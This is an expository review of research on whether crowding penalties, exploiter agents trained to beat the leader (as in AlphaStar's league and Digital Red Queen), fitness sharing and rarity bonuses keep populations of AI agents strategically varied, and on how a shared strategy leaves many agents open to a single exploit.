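Sharing every reward among all the players does not always prevent specialists from emerging. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) divide each reward in proportion to the players' influence, and specialists still emerge.

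### Adding agents without adding niches

In Lovett and Fu's game, N players choose positions on a line from 0 to 1, along which a resource is more plentiful in some places than in others. A player's influence fades with distance from its position, and its reach, σ, measures how slowly. A player with a long reach is a generalist. If all players take the same position, the only equilibrium is the average location of the resource. They stay together there as long as their reach exceeds

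σ* = s √((N − 2)/(N − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the resource, a measure of how widely it is spread. Below that threshold, players that are slightly apart gain by moving further apart.

The formula separates the number of players from the landscape, so it shows the effect of crowding when the niches stay the same. Players split up when their reach is below a threshold. On Lovett and Fu's landscape, which has two peaks and a spread of about 0.27, that threshold is 0.189 for three players and 0.239 for six. With a reach of 0.2, three players therefore share one position while six split up, which means crowding alone turns one strategy into several here. Players that learned by trial and reward, knowing only their own position, split at slightly lower values, about 0.169 and 0.226, so the result at 0.2 is the same.

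Adding players raises the threshold only up to a limit of s, because the square root approaches 1 as N grows. If the players' reach is 0.3, the shared position stays stable even with a thousand of them, each earning a thousandth of the resource. A player that moved to one side would gain too little there to make up for what it lost on the other. With only two players, the threshold is zero, so they never split, whatever their reach.

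Crowding also doesn't spread the players evenly. In one outcome, four of six players share one peak and two share the other. Each peak yields half the resource, so the four get 12.5% each and the two get 25% each. A player that jumped from the larger group to the smaller would get about 17%, but these players adjust in small steps and would first have to cross the area between the peaks, where there is less of the resource. In 97% of runs with three players and a reach of 0.125, the players never settled and kept chasing each other around the landscape.

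*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) also varied the number of agents, training up to 128 to survive on a map where food runs out and regrows slowly. Agents explored more of a fixed map when there were more of them. When the researchers divided the agents into more populations, each with its own network, the populations settled in different regions. But Suarez and colleagues caution against expecting competition to produce varied behaviour in an environment that doesn't support it.

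Crowding can also make agents more alike. *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) simulates agents that choose how much effort to put into competing for resources in two regions. When the regions were equally rich, about 75% of agents chose high effort at the lower densities, and this share rose towards 100% as more agents were added. When one region was richer, crowding there pushed some agents into the poorer one. But when the richer region had twice the resources of the other, every agent chose high effort at any density, so the spread across regions did not reflect variety in strategy.

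In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated over 60,000 agents that evolve by mutation, without any reward. In the main experiments, larger worlds started with more agents but at the same density, one per 32 squares, so we can learn little about density from the effects of scale that they found.

Their simulations do show that an unused resource helps only agents that can use it. In one run, agents wandered from the water onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. Their deaths moved most of the material needed to reproduce onto the land, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run, agents with a built-in compass learned to fetch the material and return to the water, and the population survived all 2 million steps.

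### Taking the niches away

The clearest way to tell whether niches or density-dependent checks maintain variety would be to remove the niches and see whether variety survives. Leibo and colleagues didn't try this, since Allelopathy always had two kinds of shrub. Li reports that the specialization index fell below 0.10 when the environment had a single regime, but gives no detailed results. That figure is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, in which every win in that regime raises the winner's affinity for it. According to Li's proof, individual learners in such an environment would score high on the index, and only the differences between them would vanish. Li lists having several regimes, with a different best method in each, as a condition for specialization, so even on this account competition alone is not enough.

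Lovett and Fu come closest to running the missing test. When they merged the two peaks into one, players still split up, provided their reach was short enough. Splitting up therefore doesn't require separate niches, but the resource must be spread out. If all of it lay at a single point, s and the threshold would both be zero, and the players would stay together however many there were. Lovett and Fu ran the single-peak test only with players that can calculate which small move would increase their reward. For players that learn by trial and reward, they used two peaks.

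Johnson's seven language models split into opposing blocs even though their game had no separate niches. But they began with evenly spaced dispositions, and they joined others like themselves by a rule that Johnson programmed. Mori and Johnson classified the behaviour of larger models in a similar game as 27% aggressive, 25% conservative and 48% opportunistic. Some of that variety may come from the personalities assigned in the prompts.

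In the experiments where agents learned to specialize without such help, they had a reason to leave crowded niches and other niches to move into. The second condition may be harder to meet for AI agents. A general-purpose language model can write code, answer legal questions and book travel, which corresponds to a long reach in Lovett and Fu's game. If the comparison holds, such agents could stay alike even under strong competition. A penalty on the most common strategy could still separate them, because it would reward agents for differing even where the work itself doesn't. None of these experiments included such a penalty.

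## Agents trained to beat the current leader

Researchers who build game-playing AI can put pressure on a successful strategy more directly, by training other agents to beat it. An exploiter is an agent trained only to beat a particular opponent or group of opponents. Like a virus that specializes in one strain of bacteria, it doesn't need an empty niche, because it is rewarded for exploiting the leader's weaknesses.

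Exploiters help keep several strategies in use when those strategies counter one another in a circle. But if one robust strategy beats most others, pressure on the leader may push separate populations towards that same strategy.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against itself or its earlier versions. The opponent gets stronger as the agent does, so the agent always has a suitable rival. Researchers at IBM used self-play in 1992 to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and the AI company DeepMind later used it to reach superhuman strength at Go and chess.

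Self-play works well in a ranked game, where every player's strength can be measured on a single scale. If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C, so an agent that beats its previous version will usually beat the earlier ones too. In a cyclic game, C beats A even though A beats B and B beats C.

DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain a problem with training an agent against itself. An agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, because paper beats its current self. It then learns scissors and later returns to rock, with only one strategy at any moment. Each version beats the one before, so the agent seems to improve, but the fourth version is no better than the first. DeepMind calls this forgetting, since the agent can no longer beat versions that it used to beat.

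One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent practises against an even mixture of all its past versions. If its opponents play rock, paper and scissors equally often, the agent gains nothing by specializing in one. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each option a third of the time. But the agent wastes many games on old versions it almost always beats, and DeepMind found the method too weak for the video game StarCraft II.

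### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all their opponent's buildings. They choose one of three races, each with its own units, and every type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, the first AI system to reach the game's top league.

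AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained in a "league", where they played against each other and against copies of past agents that no longer learned.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the human-trained starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat | Never |
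| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or older versions if the current ones are too strong | After every saved copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | After a quarter of saved copies |

Main agents try to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, which then learn to fix them. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, even if those strategies have weaknesses of their own. An exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league once it beats all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when a time limit runs out. Resetting an exploiter to its starting point encourages it to find a different weakness next time.

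When main agents and league exploiters play past players, they mostly meet the ones they lose to. If w is an agent's win rate against an opponent, its chance of facing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − w)^p

A higher exponent p concentrates the matches on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues leave p open, but an open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2. Suppose an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three possible opponents. Squaring one minus each win rate gives weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the matches.

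| Win rate against the opponent | Matches with p = 2 | Matches with p = 1/2 | Matches with w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 47% | 32% |

The last column shows an alternative weight that favours evenly matched opponents. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from an opponent that always beats it.

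### What the exploiters added

After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players. The final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for agents that had only imitated humans. Their human opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so the result doesn't show how well AlphaStar would do against someone who studied it over many games.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller leagues, with one race on one map, to measure what each type of agent contributed:

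| League | Rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both types of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The rating is an Elo score, as in chess. Removing the league exploiters from the full league lowered the main agents' rating by 131 points, and removing both types of exploiter lowered it by 284. The last column measures how well a league does against another league when each uses its hardest-to-exploit mixture of players.

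The size of this benefit is uncertain. The opponents used to calculate the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full league, so agents that had trained with similar exploiters may have been better prepared for them. Each exploiter also needs its own computing power, so a league with extra main agents in place of the exploiters would have been a fairer comparison.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the choice of opponents separately, in leagues without exploiters. Main agents that used only self-play reached a rating of 1,519, far above the 1,143 for fictitious self-play. But their win rate against their most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 69% for fictitious self-play. An equal mix of self-play and the weighted choice of opponents did best on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71% against the most difficult past version.

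Most of the league's variety was among the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted groups of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 had only main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents three to one among the learning agents, but that would explain only a small part of the difference. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

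The league also kept frozen copies of past players available however badly they played, so no strategy could die out. Its variety therefore doesn't show that strategies can coexist. When the researchers calculated the least exploitable mixture of players at each point in training, it consisted mainly of recent ones. One main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. If losing players could have disappeared, the league might have looked more like a series of temporary winners.

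The exploiters didn't invent most of the strategies either. The main agents' rating was 1,540 with all the human data but only 149 without any, well below the 603 of the strongest built-in computer player in the test. The main agents also received extra reward for following build orders from human games. DeepMind doubted that a diverse league could have found successful strategies without this knowledge from human play.

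### The general method

AlphaStar's league resembles a more general method called policy-space response oracles. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle here is a procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps:

1. Give each player one policy, such as acting at random, and measure how these policies do against each other.
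2. Choose a mixture of each player's policies, which states how often to use each one.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, until it is close to the best reply.
4. Add the new policies to the collection and play them against the existing ones to fill in a table of average results.
5. Calculate new mixtures from the table and return to step 3.

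The mixture of policies that each new policy trains against determines whether the method cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, if the method starts with rock and trains each new policy only against the latest one, it adds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever.

Progress is slow with equal weights, as in fictitious self-play. The best reply to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again, which wins half the time and draws the other half. Scissors becomes the best reply only once paper makes up more than two thirds of the collection.

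A third option is to train each new policy against the Nash equilibrium of the policies found so far. When the collection contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the method adds scissors. The equilibrium then plays each move a third of the time, no reply can do better, and the method stops. The method produces a mixture only in games where mixing helps. In a game whose policies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, it would put all the weight on the strongest.

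Lanctot and colleagues worry that policies trained only against an equilibrium will fail against opponents outside it, so they give every policy a minimum probability. One version updates the mixture with the replicator equation, then raises any probability that has fallen below a floor of γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.1 and ten policies, each one keeps at least 1%. The floor keeps weak policies as training partners even if they could never grow from a small share, and it does so without penalizing the common ones.

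### Who should play whom

AlphaStar's designers chose which agents trained against which. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways to make that choice in populations of four agents that all learned at the same time.

In a ranked game, a small improvement against one opponent provably never makes an agent worse against another, so the choice of opponent affects how fast an agent learns but not what it should learn. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, training against rock makes an agent more like paper, and so worse against scissors. An agent that trains against all three may receive updates that cancel out.

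The researchers tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where some rocks are stronger than others, and in Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide 100 tokens among seven areas and try to win the most areas. When every agent trained against every other, they all had the same goal and tended to adopt the same strategy. Strategies varied more when the agents were arranged in a circle and each trained to beat only the next one, so that each had a different goal and could specialize.

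Agents that trained against opponents they were losing to became harder to exploit. Those that trained against opponents they already beat became better at exploiting others, but could become easier to exploit themselves. In these simple games, more varied populations generally performed better.

The pattern partly broke down in StarCraft II, where the researchers tested five of the nine arrangements:

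| Who trains against whom | Best agent's average win rate | Unit types in use | Difference between the most similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| A one-way circle plus one agent that trains against all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Each agent against itself | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Agents in the equilibrium against those they beat | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| A one-way circle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

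Training all the agents against one another produced the most varied population, although the same arrangement had tended to make agents alike in the small games. The one-way circle produced the weakest agents. Garnelo and colleagues conclude that a fixed arrangement works well when it matches how strategies counter each other in the game, and can hinder learning when it doesn't. A regulator who wanted to use exploiters to keep AI agents varied would also need a matching arrangement, but nobody knows which strategies counter which.

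The last column also depends on how the researchers defined variety. They compared how often agents built each type of unit and scored a population by its most similar pair. A population of four can therefore score zero even if only two of its agents built much the same mix of units.

### More recent population training

Researchers still use AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents, often without its exploiters. *FootsiesGym* (2026) applies it to a fighting game. The agent plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against old copies. It chooses among the old copies with an exponent of 1/2, which spreads matches more evenly than squaring does. The number of copies is limited, so new ones eventually replace old ones, and an old strategy can be lost altogether, unlike in AlphaStar's league.

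*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes an agent that learned a card game well enough to beat open-source language models. It trained against a pool of fixed opponents, such as a simple rule-based program, and copies of itself. A new copy joined the pool every 10,000 games and none ever left, so copies eventually made up most of the pool. The designers therefore set a minimum chance of selecting a fixed opponent. Like the floor in Lanctot and colleagues' method, this protects variety in the training pool by giving the minority a guaranteed chance of selection.

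Other recent work reduces the number of games that response-oracle methods need. With ten policies per player, there are 100 combinations to measure in a two-player game and 1,000 in a three-player game. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn from fewer games, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the simulated games used to compare policies.

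Language models can now write the competing strategies as programs. In 2025, Dharna, Lu and Clune used them to create players for two-player games, and Bachrach and colleagues used them within the response-oracle method to play checkers. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses them to write readable policies. The models' programming knowledge may partly replace the human games that AlphaStar needed. None of this work directly tests whether pressure on the leader keeps strategies varied, but an experiment published in January 2026 comes closer.

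### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that fight each other in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The title comes from a hypothesis in biology that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals. The programs, called warriors, share the 8,000 memory cells of a simulated computer, where they can overwrite each other's code as well as their own. Each is written to make the others crash. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

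The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors and modify existing ones. Test each in battles that include all previous champions, and reward it for surviving and for outlasting the others.
3. Make the best warrior the new champion and add it to the set of past champions, which never change.
4. Repeat with the larger set of opponents.

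The pressure to beat the latest champion weakens as the set of opponents grows. That champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth. The researchers also ran versions that kept only the most recent champion or the last three. The version with only the most recent champion comes close to training agents purely to beat the current leader.

Within each round, a method called MAP-Elites keeps the search varied. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior competes only with the one already in its cell, so a successful type can't fill the whole grid. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced significantly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Keeping the candidates varied therefore helped the search find strong champions, but the champions did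 not have to remain varied.

The researchers first evolved each warrior against a single opponent, using 294 programs written by people. Together, the warriors defeated or tied 96.3% of the human programs. But the average warrior defeated or tied only 27.9%, because each had specialized in beating its own opponent.

They then ran the full algorithm 96 times, each time from a different human program. As the rounds went on, the champions on average defeated or tied more of the 317 human programs they had not trained against. One of the best warriors the researchers present defeated 80% of the human programs and tied another 4%.

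To compare the runs, the researchers represented each champion's behaviour by its scores in one-on-one battles against the 317 human-written programs. They represented its code by a list of numbers that a separate AI model calculated from the program's text, so that similar texts had similar numbers. Over the rounds, the champions of different runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed about as varied.

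Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards a single general-purpose behaviour. They compare it with the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do a similar job. The pull was weak and visible only across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Some of the similarity in results may come from the warriors getting better rather than from fighting more alike. If two warriors each beat half of the human programs, and their wins were independent, they would have the same result against a given program 50% of the time. If each beat 80%, they would have the same result 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though their methods were no more alike.

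Similar scores still matter for safety, because warriors with the same pattern of results lose to the same opponents, and comparing only their code would miss this. The code measure was also informative, since a simple statistical model using a similar measure could predict 46% of the variation in how many human programs a warrior could handle.

The 96 runs didn't interact, so none displaced another. They drifted towards similar results, but the experiment doesn't show one strategy taking over a shared population. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many lineages evolve together as a next step.

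### Why the same pressure can have opposite effects

Training agents to beat the current leader can preserve variety when strategies beat one another in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, which loses to scissors, so each new leader makes a different strategy worth using. In a game where players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, the best reply to a strong player is a stronger one, so agents that try to beat the leader all improve in the same way.

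Real games contain both cycles and steady improvement. AlphaStar's exploiters countered one another in circles, while its main agents became steadily stronger. In Core War, training warriors against a history of ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Having more opponents made it harder for a warrior to succeed by countering just one of them.

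The number of opponents can change which strategy is best. Suppose a specialist always beats its target but only 28% of other programs, while a generalist beats 80% of all programs. Against the target alone, the specialist wins every battle and the generalist wins 80%. Against ten different opponents including the target, the specialist beats an average of 3.5 and the generalist beats 8. Training against many past opponents therefore favours a generalist, and separate populations may find similar generalists.

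This could explain the drift in Core War, but the experiment doesn't prove that pressure on the leader caused it. Equally long searches without past champions as opponents might show the same drift, and Kumar and colleagues don't report that comparison for behaviour. All the runs also used the same language model, which could have steered them towards similar solutions, although the lasting variety in their code makes this less likely.

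Designers face a trade-off in choosing what exploiters target. If exploiters attack only the current leader, they can keep replacing one weakness with another and never produce a robust agent. Exploiters that draw on every past strategy can make the leader robust, which is what AlphaStar's designers wanted. A robust leader is safer to use, but it may leave less room for alternatives, which could reduce the population's variety.

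### Exploiters respond to strength, not to share

Neither AlphaStar's league nor Digital Red Queen is a density-dependent check. AlphaStar's league weights each opponent by how often an agent loses to it, and Digital Red Queen includes every past champion once, no matter how many later warriors resemble it.

The difference is clearest when the strongest strategy is rare. Suppose the pool contains nine copies of A, which the learning agent beats 90% of the time, and one copy of B, which it beats only 20% of the time. With squared weights, the nine copies of A together weigh 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while B weighs 0.64. B therefore gets 88% of the matches, although it makes up only 10% of the pool. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this effect because an even mixture would let an agent ignore strong but rare strategies. A check meant to protect rare strategies would instead make the agent train less against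 B.

Being a target also doesn't have to harm a strategy. A frozen copy loses nothing when others practise against it, and a main agent can learn from its defeats. AlphaStar's main exploiters performed worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters were therefore becoming less effective at limiting the leader. The Malthusian agents, by contrast, could not remove the disadvantage of crowding just by getting stronger, because the room on each island stayed limited.

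Exploiters could become a density-dependent check if someone assigned more of them to more common strategies. Suppose the number of exploiters attacking a strategy is proportional to its share, and every flaw they find harms all the agents using that strategy. The expected harm to each agent would then rise in proportion to the strategy's share, like the penalty c times x in the two-strategy model. But developers would fix the flaws, so c would shrink unless the exploiters kept finding new ones. If c fell below the payoff gap, the leading strategy could still take over, though with fewer known weaknesses than before.

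## A learning rule that pays agents for being rare

A designer can also penalize a common strategy without training exploiters, by lowering the score agents learn from as more of them act alike. Computer scientists have done this since the 1980s with fitness sharing, described in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Goldberg and Richardson, 1987). A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by copying the best candidates with random changes. The candidates often become copies of one solution, so the search misses others that are just as good.

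### Splitting a score among similar agents

Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score, f, by m, the number of candidates like it, counting itself:

shared score = f/m

Suppose 30 agents choose between two niches worth 10 and 5, and the agents in each niche share its value equally. With 15 agents in each, those in the first earn 0.67 and those in the second earn 0.33, so agents move to the first. They stop moving when the split reaches 20 and 10, because everyone then earns 0.5. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, treat this split, proportional to each niche's value, as the ideal.

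Dividing a score is a stronger check than subtracting a penalty. In the two-strategy model, B dies out unless the penalty c exceeds the payoff gap. If A and B instead divide payoffs of 1.10 and 1.00 among their users, A settles at 52% of the population. Even if A's payoff were ten times B's, one agent in eleven would still use B. The drawback is that fitness sharing protects bad strategies as much as good ones.

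Most pairs of agents are neither identical nor completely different, so in practice m counts each neighbour as a fraction:

m = Σ sh(d), where sh(d) = 1 − d/σ if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between two candidates and σ is the distance at which they no longer count as similar. A candidate with one exact copy and one neighbour halfway to σ has m = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

When agents in different niches are partly similar, there is again a threshold. If all 30 agents are in the better niche, each earns 10/30. A newcomer to the weaker niche, with similarity s to the others, earns about 5/(30s), so it earns more than they do only if s is below 0.5. With s = 0.25, the better niche ends up with 78% of the agents, and with s = 0.5 it ends up with all of them. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* shows that the condition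 for a newcomer to earn more is the same as the ecologists' test of invasion when rare.

Measuring similarity by degree also closes the loophole left by strain-specific viruses, because twenty versions of an AI model that behaved almost alike would have to share one score. But someone must choose σ, which Sareni and Krähenbühl call the method's major flaw because it requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are. If σ is too large, agents with useful differences count as copies.

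*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys mathematical proofs of when such methods work. In one test problem, candidates are strings of ones and zeros, and a string scores higher the closer it is to being all ones or all zeros. Without a check, a population that isn't too large almost always ends up entirely at one of these two equal peaks. Banning exact duplicates doesn't help, because near-copies take over. With fitness sharing, a population of three or more finds both peaks quickly, but a population of two fails more than half the time.

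These results assume that the search adds one new candidate at a time. If it adds many at once, a successful cluster can produce so many offspring that sharing lowers every member's score, and the whole cluster may die out. The same overshoot occurs when all agents switch strategies together.

### Doing well and failing together

AI agents usually learn by adjusting how often they take each action. *The Clone Game*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives such agents a bonus for being rare. It appears to be the closest test so far of whether a density-dependent check can keep AI agents varied.

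Researchers usually judge learning agents by how much they earn in total, how much any one agent could gain by switching strategy alone (the Nash gap), and how much more an agent would have earned by always taking the best single action (external regret). The paper proves that a population can get the best possible score on all three measures even though one exploit works on every member.

Suppose 100 purchasing agents all verify sellers with the same test because it is the most accurate. None of them could do better by switching, but a fraudster who learns to pass that test can cheat all 100.

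The paper measures this exposure as "strategic collision" and proves that it equals the expected rate at which an exploit of one agent's action also works on another. If an exploit works only on agents that take the same action, collision is the chance that two agents act alike, which in a large population is the Simpson index of their actions.

### Ecological Mirror Descent

The paper's learning rule, Ecological Mirror Descent or Eco-MD, adds a rarity bonus and a "private niche" to a standard rule called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. The abstract describes these parts only in words, but a rule that combines them could look like this:

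new weight = old weight × exp(η(u + λr + v))

Each agent keeps a weight for every action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. An action's payoff is u, and η sets the learning speed. With only these two terms, the rule is Hedge. If η is 1, Hedge shifts weight from B to A as fast as the replicator equation shifted users in the two-strategy model.

The second term is the rarity bonus, in which r measures how rare the action is in the population and λ sets the size of the bonus. If r is 1 − x, where x is the action's share, the bonus is λ − λx. The first λ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The −λx is the penalty c times x from the two-strategy model, with λ in place of c. Unlike this bonus, the favourite-regime bonus in NichePopulation didn't depend on how many learners had the same favourite.

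The last term, v, represents the private niche, presumably a small preference for certain actions that differs from agent to agent. It doesn't change as an action becomes more common, so it isn't a density-dependent check.

The researchers compared Eco-MD with Hedge in six matrix games (games whose payoffs fit in a table) and kept the payoffs the same throughout. Attack success is how often a single attempted exploit works.

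| Average over six games | Hedge | Eco-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.613 | 0.472 |
| Collision | 0.569 | 0.430 |
| Welfare, relative to Hedge | 100% | 94% |

Eco-MD therefore reduced both attack success and collision by about a quarter. In a separate test, agents were also less exposed to a single exploit after the payoffs changed partway through.

Whether this is worth 6% of welfare depends on how often attacks come and how much damage they do. With one attack per round, Eco-MD is worth using on average only if a successful attack does damage equal to more than about 43% of a round's earnings (0.06/0.141). With one every ten rounds, the damage must exceed four rounds' earnings. The case for Eco-MD is stronger if harm grows faster than the number of agents affected, as when many simultaneous failures make a whole market collapse.

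The protection is also limited. A collision of 0.430 corresponds to about 2.3 equally common actions, up from 1.8 under Hedge, so an attacker who can try two or three different exploits would still reach most of the agents.

The published abstract omits details needed to judge these figures, including which games the agents played, how many agents there were, how large the bonus was and how much the results varied. Most importantly, it doesn't report separate results for the rarity bonus and the private niche. If the private preferences produced most of the effect, the experiment supports giving agents different preferences but provides little evidence about penalizing popularity.

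### Why the bonus fades

*The Clone Game* proves that if the bonus and the other ecological pressure fade over time, agents still learn with almost no regret, apart from an explicit added term. If the bonus didn't fade, it could keep agents choosing a worse action forever.

But fading also removes the protection. Suppose the bonus in round t is 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds it averages only about 0.02, so the agents lose little by following it. After round 100, however, it is smaller than the 0.10 payoff gap between A and B, and A starts to take over completely. A designer can't have both vanishing regret and lasting variety when one action really is better.

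A fading bonus is more promising when the actions earn equal rewards, because only chance then pushes the population back towards one of them. It can also have a lasting effect when agents prefer whatever is common. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) describes a population in which a growing bonus for one strategy changes nothing at first, then makes everyone switch. The agents keep using the new strategy even after the bonus becomes slightly negative. In that case, a temporary bonus changes which strategy dominates but doesn't preserve variety.

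### When identical agents cannot separate

A rarity bonus can also fail because the agents are too similar to respond to it differently. In *The Symmetry Trap* (ICML 2026), Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games in which agents do best by choosing different actions. They prove that agents that start identical and learn by gradual improvement stay identical, and settle on a shared outcome that is often worse for everyone.

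Suppose two identical agents choose between two charging points. Each earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they collide. If the other agent picks the first point with probability q, an agent's expected reward changes at the rate 1 − 2q as it raises its own probability of picking that point. If both agents start at 80%, the rate is −0.6 for both, so they lower their probabilities equally until both reach 50%. They then collide half the time and earn 0.5 each on average, although each could earn 1 if they always took different points.

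Now suppose the agents start at 51% and 49%. The rate is +0.02 for the first agent and −0.02 for the second, so they move apart until each has its own charging point. A rarity bonus speeds up this separation but can't start it, because it pushes identical agents towards the less used point by the same amount, and they only reach 50% sooner. This may be why Eco-MD includes a private niche as well as a bonus.

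In this example any initial difference is enough, but Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold below which differences in the agents' design are too small to free them from a shared strategy. They report sharp changes at the predicted thresholds in experiments with simple learning agents, language models and simulated firms. They call the welfare lost when agents are identical the "Price of Monoculture". In their abstract, they report that the losses were statistically significant but give no figure.

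The trap is worst for small groups. If 1,000 agents each choose between two options at random with equal probability, each option will usually get between about 470 and 530 of them, so the population is varied even though its members are identical. With only two agents, both will make the same choice half the time.

Identical agents may also come to behave differently through experience. Challet and Zhang describe a version of the minority game in which clones of the best player replace the worst. They note that clones eventually fill the population but can still make different choices, because each keeps its own scores for its strategies. Copies of a language model that start each task with the same instructions and no memory lack that source of difference.

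### Asking language models to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to a reward for being different. They asked 16 models and 301 people questions such as "name any city in the world". One group had no reason to match or differ, another was offered a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and a third was offered one for giving a different answer. The people could win a dollar, while the models only read about a reward in their instructions. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

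| Reward | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

Copies of a model agreed less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing, so models can respond to such an incentive without training. But they still agreed almost seven times as often as people did. The results varied greatly between models. With the reward, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as with no incentive.

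The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies that reason alike can choose the same obscure answer. Telling the models they faced an identical copy had little effect. Pairing different models, giving them different personas and adding randomness all reduced agreement, but the added randomness also made them worse at matching when they were rewarded for it. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

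Giving agents different names isn't enough to make them divide up a task. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness turned off, the pair never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels didn't determine who should take which ball.

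The researchers then told each agent to work out how to divide the whole task and take the part that matched its role. Across a wider set of tasks, including some where agents had to choose the same target, this raised success to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. So a private niche probably works only if it changes what an agent does.

### Who pays for variety

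Eco-MD assumes that agents accept its learning rule, but each agent has a reason not to. The rarity bonus affects what an agent learns but doesn't add to its earnings. In the two-strategy model with A at 75%, agents using B earn 1.00, while an agent that ignores the bonus and always chooses A earns 1.10. Its owner gets the extra income and still benefits from the variety that others provide, but that variety disappears if enough owners let their agents ignore the bonus.

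A regulator could solve this by paying the bonus in real money, funded by a charge on common strategies. Agents would then have a reason to seek rare strategies, but also to fake variety.

Markets may provide some reward for rarity without such a rule. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, shows in a mathematical model that producers competing for customers gain from offering something different, which favours a variety of AI models. In some games, copying also directly lowers a player's gains. *On the Minority Game* finds that in a minority game with 101 players, a player's average gain falls as the number of exact copies of it grows, and reaches zero at about 20 copies.

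The benefit of variety has limits too. Ballestero and colleagues calculate an example in which two firms use AI to screen job applicants. If both systems use the same documents, 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% if one uses CVs and the other uses letters. This relative gain of about 6% is roughly the size of the loss under Eco-MD, though that loss was in quite different games.

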